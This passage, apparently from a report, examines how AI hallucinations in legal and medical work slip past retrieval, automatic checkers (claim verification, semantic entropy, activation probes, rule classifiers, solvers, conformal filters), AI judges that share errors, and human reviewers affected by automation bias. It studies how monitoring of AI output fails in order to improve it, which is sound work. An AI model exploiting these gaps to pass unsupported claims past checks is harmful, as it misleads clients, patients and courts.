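A model may also answer from its training data even when a retrieved source contradicts it. Magesh and colleagues warn that this is likely when a special rule conflicts with a general one, because the training text will contain the general rule far more often. Florida had a four-year limit for decades, so that limit probably appears in the training text much more often than the two-year limit that replaced it. If the model gives the four-year limit for a client whose crash happened in April 2023, the client could miss the deadline and lose the right to sue.

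Models remember a lot of case law. When Demir showed them only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest models picked the correct holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Removing names and citations from the full passages lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so the models were not depending on recognizing the case. In this test, though, what the models remembered usually agreed with the passage. Demir also cites earlier work with a colleague in which models checking citations sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead of the text they were given.

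Models can depart from a document even when it is complete and nothing contradicts it, as they did when summarizing short texts and hospital records. The hospital results probably better reflect retrieval in practice, because Epic's tool first had to choose which notes to use.

### Which errors change

Retrieval works best on arbitrary facts that are rare in training text, because a search can find a fact that appears only once in the library. A publisher can also add a new statute to the library the day it takes effect, without retraining the model. Invented cases should also become rarer, because software can check whether each citation matches a document in the library.

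Retrieval does much less for errors of judgment. A tool that finds the right Florida statute still has to apply it to the date of the crash. It can retrieve the facts of a particular case only if the firm connects it to the client's file.

Retrieval also introduces errors. AI-Assisted Research described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist, apparently because it had retrieved a 1996 court decision that made a similar claim. STARA gave a formula for weekly benefits in Michigan that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The formula is still in the state's code, so even an official, up-to-date source can supply an outdated answer.

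None of these studies ran the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval, so we can't tell from them how many errors retrieval adds. In the closest comparison, AI-Assisted Research, which seems to have used GPT-4, made fewer errors in total than GPT-4 alone. The vendors and the researchers disagree partly about what counts as a hallucination. Retrieval comes close to solving the problem if only nonexistent cases count, but if misread and inapplicable cases count too, it solves perhaps half of it or less, judging by the tools that outsiders have tested.

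The errors that remain can be harder to spot. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used Westlaw's newer assistant, CoCounsel, to draft two appeal briefs from the trial court documents. Every case the judges questioned was real, but three quotations appeared in none of the cited sources. One case had upheld the kind of longer sentence that a brief said it reversed. The lawyer spent six hours on the first draft without noticing. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

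According to Demir, a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 19, 2026, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real source for something it didn't support. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the people involved were representing themselves. Many of them therefore probably used ordinary chatbots instead of legal research tools. Still, in those 933 matters, checking that the cited sources existed would not have been enough. If a brief cites 20 cases, checking that they exist might take 10 minutes, at half a minute each, while reading them to see whether they support the argument would take five hours, at 15 minutes each.

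## What automatic output checks catch and miss

Few law firms can spend five hours reading cases for every brief, so many organizations want software to find the errors first. An automatic output check tests a finished answer before anyone relies on it. Some checks compare the answer with a source or a written rule. Others look for signs that the model was guessing, which doesn't require a source.

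### Comparing claims with a source

A long answer can contain one wrong dose among twenty correct statements. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a checker judging the whole answer at once can easily miss an isolated error. Most fact checkers therefore first use a language model to split the answer into single claims.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes one such checker. The checker splits an answer into claims, and must keep every "not", "may", number and date, because losing one can change the meaning. It then searches the source for passages that support or contradict each claim and gives a verdict. If any claim is unsupported, it flags the whole answer.

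Splitting answers into separate claims seems to work well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

Judging the claims is harder. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the best system averaged 71% on a measure that weights supported and unsupported claims equally, where guessing would score 50%. In *JointCQ* (2025), however, the checking model did well on a sample of 50 claims per language, and more of the trouble seemed to come from badly written claims and search queries, which are produced before the checking step.

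A larger test suggests that the verdicts are a serious problem. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five passages from the guidelines. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search methods. They reviewed all 606 of the checker's objections by hand, and a doctor examined every apparent error.

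Only 284 of the checker's objections (47%) were to claims that contradicted the guidelines. In 235 cases, the claim agreed with the guidelines and the checker was wrong. The other 87 claims came from another source or a different version of the guidelines. Most studies of such checkers count every objection as a detected error, which here would have doubled the number of errors the checker appeared to catch.

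The checker was also inconsistent. The 284 valid objections concerned 59 distinct errors, and a single run caught only 36% to 41% of those errors. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Both ranges are probably too high, because the 59 include only errors that the checker flagged at least once.

To look for errors the checker had missed, the doctor judged 100 claims it had passed, without seeing its verdicts. An estimated 3.2% of passed claims were wrong, but the sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%. The errors were subtle. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

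When the checker flagged a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but that figure counts only errors the checker still flagged. If 3.2% of the 14,274 claims it passed were wrong, there were about 450 more errors, or roughly one for every four answers. Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged at the end. Some correct claims became wrong because the checker had flagged them by mistake.

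### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Even a much better checker can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 85% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag 170 false claims and 490 true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| True claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
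| All claims | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

Only about 26% of the flagged claims are actually false. As with Hron and colleagues' detectors, flags are less reliable when errors are rare, because there are more true claims to flag by mistake. The check is still useful, since 0.32% of the claims it passes are false, compared with 2% of the original set.

False alarms become a bigger problem when one flagged claim can hold up a whole answer. If each answer makes 20 claims, and errors and flags are independent from one claim to the next, about 33% of answers contain a false claim, but the checker flags 75% of all answers. About 6% of unflagged answers still contain an error.

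### Asking the same question several times

Some questions have no approved source to check against. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, tests instead whether the model keeps giving the same answer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a collection of detectors for comparison, describes the procedure. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second, smaller model then groups answers that imply each other, so "two years" and "24 months" count as one answer. Finally, software adds up the probability of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy:

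H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the share of the probability in group c, and a higher H means more disagreement. Suppose a lawyer's tool answers a question about a filing deadline ten times. It answers "two years" seven times, "four years" twice and "three years" once. If all ten answers have equal weight, H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. H would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if they all differed. The organization chooses a cut-off and treats an answer as suspect when H is above it.

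This method misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a client hurt in Florida in April 2023 has two years to sue. If the model answers "four years" all ten times, the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.88 on trivia questions for a small Llama model, but only 0.74 on a biomedical question set and 0.69 on a medical one. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tested related measures of uncertainty on ten models and eight datasets, and several had a median AUROC of about 0.65.

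The results can be even worse with images. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), semantic entropy scored between 0.39 and 0.58 when five models answered questions about pictures from inside the digestive tract.

### Reading the model's activations

Asking a model a question ten times takes about ten times as much computation as asking it once. Another approach takes less computation and uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to recognize patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany false statements.

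In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) concentrated on details such as names, dates and citations. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the details in other models' answers as supported or unsupported. The probe then learned to give every token a probability of belonging to an unsupported detail:

p = σ(w · h + b)

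Here h is the list of activations for that token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score for a name is the highest score of any token in it. The probe can flag a name as the model writes it.

The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B. For the last column, the researchers also trained small additions to the model itself to make errors easier to detect.

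| Type of answer | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with additions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long health answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

The best probe caught only about 72% of the unsupported details in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues don't consider that reliable enough for practical use. They also tried having the system answer "I don't know" whenever a score rose too high, but reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

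Label errors limit how well the probes can be trained and tested. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labeling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probes mainly detect invented details, so they may miss a false connection between real things, such as a real court case cited for a point the court didn't decide.

Most companies that use a commercial model can't see its activations. But probes trained on one open model worked nearly as well on text from another, so a company might be able to run the commercial model's answers through an open model and probe those activations instead.

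Some published scores for these detectors are misleadingly high. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In one popular dataset, HaluEval, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer, and a simple comparison of their wording scored 0.98 without using the model. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

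Two probes scored 0.91 for Llama-3.3-70B on another dataset, HaluBench. The wording comparison scored 0.77, so some of the probes' success may also come from how the dataset was built. On RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved documents, the same two probes scored 0.46 and 0.47. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include one score of 0.78 and one of 0.39. A law firm with a retrieval tool therefore has little reason to replace claim checking with these probes.

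### Testing written rules

Some rules are easy to test. If every message about a fund must include a fixed risk warning, ordinary software can search for the exact words. A ban on unsuitable advice is harder to test because a model can give such advice in many ways, so companies usually use a classifier, which is software that labels text as breaking a rule or not.

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier and a test from 3,120 Chinese financial regulatory documents. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if it catches most violations and most of its flags are right. When checking models' responses, GPT-5.1 scored 64 out of 100 and the best general safety classifier scored 73. Their own classifier, FinGuard, scored 85, but the Alibaba team that developed it also wrote the test.

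FinGuard did much worse on unfamiliar rules. Financial experts wrote 100 customer requests that broke consumer-protection policies from new sources. FinGuard's F1 score of 68.42 implies that it caught 52 of them. After training on the policies, it caught 88. Every request broke a rule, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

Models are also less accurate at identifying broken rules when the rules have exceptions. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of about 21 rules on average, and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. That fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model couldn't have learned in training.

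Listing exactly which rules an answer broke is a demanding test. If a model judges each of 21 rules with 97% accuracy, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right only 53% of the time. At 91% accuracy per rule, that falls to about 14%. The drop in exact-list scores therefore reflects a smaller drop in accuracy on each rule. But legal rules have many exceptions, and a compliance officer needs to know which rule an answer broke.

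False alarms matter here too. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports on a classifier that checked 12,000 records of AI agents' actions, about 42% of which broke a policy. It missed 9.9% of the violations and flagged 9.0% of the compliant records. If only 1% of a company's records broke a policy, the same rates would produce about 90 correct flags and 890 false ones per 10,000 records. Only about 40% of the test records contained enough information to settle whether they complied. A classifier checking the broker's chatbot has the same problem if it is given the advice but not the customer's finances.

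Formal logic can also be used to check answers against rules with precise conditions, such as who is eligible for a benefit. Someone first writes the rules as logical statements, often with help from a language model. A model then translates each question and answer into the same form, and a solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true, looks for contradictions.

The Florida deadline can be written as two logical rules, one for injuries before the law changed and one for later injuries. If an answer gives two years instead of four for a crash in January 2023, the solver finds a contradiction every time. But if the translation into logic leaves out the date of the crash, the solver may not detect the error.

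*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) points out that when a language model is paired with a solver, the solver can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the logical statements, but not that those statements match the original text. The model can also introduce an error when it puts the solver's result into words. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tries to fix the first problem by checking the translation into logic with fixed language rules and a solver instead of a model's assessment.

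Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check of this kind. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show how well the product catches wrong responses, because a check that approved everything would recognize every correct one. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that language models do the translation and tells customers to test it. The product only reports problems, so customers have to build their own way of blocking bad answers.

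### Deleting claims to meet an error target

For all these checks, a company must decide how suspicious a claim has to be before the software acts on it. Conformal methods use examples to set this cut-off so that the remaining text meets a chosen error target. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for answers written from documents.

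The company first collects questions like those it expects, has the model answer them, and splits the answers into claims. A scoring program rates how well the documents support each claim, and someone labels each claim true or false. For every question, software finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the company sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. It then deletes every claim in a new answer that doesn't score above this cut-off. The guarantee is:

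P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The accepted error rate, α, is 0.1 for a 90% target. It applies to whole answers, so an answer with one false claim left in it counts as a failure.

Meeting the target can require deleting many claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. All ten will be true only about 60% of the time. If the scores didn't separate true claims from false ones, the filter could keep only about two claims per answer and meet a 90% target, since 0.95² is 0.9025. A 99% target would require deleting nearly everything.

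Better scores keep more text, but Chen and colleagues found that strict targets still left many answers empty or useless. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims. They also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as large language models did, with far less computation.

The guarantee also assumes that the examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. *CLEAR* (2025) describes this assumption as often unrealistic. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models, the share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) notes that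 changing a model's settings after choosing the cut-off can also break the assumption.

Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough similar claims to the examples brought that share back to the target, but many more answers were empty.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If a tenth of a hospital's questions were about rare conditions, it could meet a 90% target with 95% of answers correct for common conditions and 45% for rare ones. The guarantee also depends on the labels. Chen and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to label claims as true or false, after comparing its labels with human ones. If the labeling model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, the filter could meet its target according to the labels and still let those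 mistakes through.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the trend gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

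When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so shared errors make it too lenient. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and found that these judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company. A company that checks a cheap model with a better one from the same developer could therefore underestimate the cheap model's error rate.

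Checking outputs with a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models and two decision models on essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other text that people had already graded. One of the decision models was Jev, the cautious model from Demir's legal test. On the grades where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent.

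In a further calculation, a language model took over the cases where a decision model was unsure. This improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen using the correct answers. More expensive language models didn't do better. Some of the shared errors may only be differences in grading standards, because the human graders had followed different instructions.

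A second model was more useful in the heart-guideline study. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the cheaper checker's decisions. It agreed with 234 of the 284 valid objections, but also with 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. Acting only on objections both models made would have raised the share of valid ones from 47% to 61%, but would also have dropped 50 valid objections. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so a model from another developer might have done better.

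GPT-5.4 also reviewed 300 claims that the first checker had passed, and disputed 11. The doctor found that 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims that both models had accepted. Disagreement between the models is therefore a good way to choose which claims a person should read.

A check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment is less likely to share its mistakes. *Position* (2026) argues that a model used as a judge will always accept some errors, while a solver can verify every step correctly expressed in logic. The database check that Alber's team built is another example. These checks are limited to what a database, a calculator or an exact comparison can settle. An exact comparison would have caught the invented quotations in the *United States v. Farris* brief, but not its false account of what a real case had decided.

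## How well human reviewers find the remaining errors

Somebody has to read a real case to notice that a brief misdescribes it. Many organizations therefore have a doctor, lawyer or analyst read the model's output before anyone uses it. Researchers test how well this works by planting errors in AI output, giving it to qualified people and counting the errors they miss.

### Doctors editing drafted messages

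Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospital systems use a language model to draft the replies. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to edit and send 18 such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

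The 20 doctors missed two-thirds of these four errors on average, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five caught the error about the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that the doctor checked the facts, although studies of these tools often measure how much doctors edit.

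The study was small and had no comparison group of doctors writing replies without AI. Some of the doctors in the study might have missed the blood clot without the AI draft, though they would have had no reason to repeat its misspelling. Their catch rate was still lower than the 60% in the earlier example of layered checks. If an automatic checker leaves 10 errors, a reviewer who finds a third of them leaves 6 or 7, compared with 4 at the 60% rate.

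### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

In their 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice was error-free for half the doctors, who served as the comparison group. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

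The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3% and ranked it first in 76.1% of cases. The 76.1% figure includes the three cases in which their advice was sound. If all six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well with sound advice, the doctors given flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

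So the participants often resisted the bad advice or never saw it. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. The trial also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because both groups had access to AI.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

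When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so the estimated effect of showing the suggestion is 17 percentage points. The study was too small to measure this effect precisely, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Much of the agreement arose because the same cases led both the doctors and the software to the wrong diagnosis. This kind of overlap makes a second check less useful than its catch rate suggests.

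The assistant also helped. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

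| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The experiment used ratings without persuasive text and involved no language model, so it shows that a rating alone can mislead experts.

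### Why reviewers miss errors

All these results are consistent with automation bias. The EU's AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of this bias, but bad advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Qazi's study even after they had 20 hours of training.

Biro and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study paid less attention because most of the drafts were sound. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained an error. A good model might make a serious error in only one draft out of 100, so a reviewer would read many more sound drafts between errors and might become even less attentive. But doctors may be more careful when a real patient is waiting for the reply.

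Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to spot, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Indirect evidence comes from speech-recognition software, which makes clumsier mistakes than language models do. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of automated medical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures appear to be the share of notes with at least one such error. Reviewers may catch these errors more easily because a misheard word often doesn't fit its sentence, and a doctor who was in the room may remember what the patient said.

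The same review warns that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The errors in Biro's two most dangerous drafts were omissions. A reply about stomach bugs can be true in every sentence and still leave out a child's diabetic emergency.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, also reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In law, Hicks matches each kind of mistake with the check that catches it. Besides looking up a case and reading it, a lawyer can use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision, to see whether it is still good law. The errors left after these quick checks are the slowest to find. For example, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can tell that a brief concedes a point the client didn't need to give up.

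Some reviewers have almost no time to check a brief. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute, and he accepted responsibility for its invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had violated conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

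### Errors that reached courts and a government

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. The list had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, most often invented citations. He leaves out mere allegations but includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The count depends on which cases are included. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 British cases in October by counting suspected and confirmed ones together.

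Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed Charlotin's list on October 12, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, so the list's total is not a count of lawyers punished. The median was $3,000 among the lawyers' entries that gave a dollar figure.

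A reviewer can fail even after someone has pointed out the error, as one recent sanction shows. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing cited real cases but included quotations that did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of what the cases said. Brinsa observes that changing the punctuation was easier than reading the decisions and checking the argument against them. The lawyer led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had adopted an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

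Courts can be harsher. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the federal appeals court for the western states fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that a lesser penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they filed their correction.

A policy on reviewing AI output may also miss text that people don't think of as AI output. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a November Guardian report that a senior prosecutor had cited an invented case in England's High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search.

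In court, the opposing side also reads the filings and has a strong reason to find mistakes. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer noticed that the defense's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. The defense then filed more fake citations, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23.

But opposing lawyers miss errors too. In the California case *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations but denied the other side its legal fees. ABA Journal reports that the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from the court's own order.

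Outside the courts, a fabricated reference may be published before such a reader sees it. Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for a report on its welfare system and published it in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and quoted invented words from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had raised the alarm, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

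Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Its revised report disclosed the use of a generative AI system and removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). Deloitte wrote in the new version that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). That may be true, but it suggests that the invented sources had never supported the findings.

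### Why these cases don't give an error rate

To get a rate, we would need to know how many documents people wrote with AI and how many errors nobody noticed. In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, Clio, which sells software to law firms, divided 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023. The result was one hallucination per 41,000 cases, or about 0.002%. Clio warns that the count leaves out errors nobody caught. The 40 million also includes all the cases in which nobody used AI.

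Clio estimates that those cases involve about 200 million filings. If people used AI for 1% of them, each of the 955 documented cases involved one bad filing, and courts noticed a tenth of the bad ones, the error rate among AI-assisted filings would be about 0.5%. If people instead used AI for 10% of filings and courts noticed half of the bad ones, the rate would be about 0.01%. The documented cases are consistent with both rates, although the first is 50 times the second.

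The trend is also hard to interpret. Robert reports that the number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin, who doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts, mainly credits better models and tools. That is plausible, since software can easily catch nonexistent cases. But judges may rule months after a filing, and Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them, so the most recent figures may rise. A fall could also mean that more of the remaining errors are misreadings of real cases, which courts are less likely to notice.

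### Changes that help reviewers

Warning reviewers about doubtful answers can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier design with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT. Again, three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, they were also shown an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average of three models from different families.

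The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the lights and how much from the general accuracy figure. The lights may also work less well in a hospital than they did in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors. The three rating models had no particular reason to share those errors, whereas models often share the mistakes they make on their own. As with any automatic check, reviewers may start to ignore the lights if most warnings are false alarms.

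Showing the model's reasoning has less certain benefits. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 real cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The errors in the AI output were GPT-4's own.

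Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The other two groups did not clearly improve. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors, but their figures only partly support this. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output.

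GPT-4 was also right more often when it gave its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. Reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

When the ranked list's first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that diagnosis 80% of the time. The list seems to have made its top choice more convincing, although doctors often use such lists to keep an open mind.

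Linking each claim to its source passage makes checking faster. Since people defer more to a model's output when checking is hard, links should help them catch misquotations and wrong doses. Links would help less with omissions, because an allergy missing from the text has no sentence to link. Reviewers can also mistake the presence of a link for proof and never open it.

Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the model's. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. Because the study compared each student's two rankings, it doesn't show whether ranking first protected them from bad advice. Still, a hospital that keeps both answers can see when a doctor replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The method suits diagnosis better than drafting, where writing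 a first version would remove the reason for using the model.

A second reader helps, but less than we might hope. We can use Biro's results to calculate how often several of the 20 doctors, picked at random and working separately, would all miss the same error.

| Number of doctors | All miss an error that 13 of the 20 missed | All miss the child's diabetic emergency, which 15 missed |
|---|---|---|
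| One | 65% | 75% |
| Two | 41% | 55% |
| Three | 25% | 40% |

Three doctors cost three times as much as one, and all three would still miss the dangerous reply about the child two times in five. The second and third doctors might miss it more often if they knew that a colleague had already approved it.

A company can plant errors to measure its reviewers, as suggested earlier, and this may also keep them alert because they see errors more often. Airport security services do the same when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer finds 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. The company also needs a reliable way to remove the planted errors before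 a document goes out.

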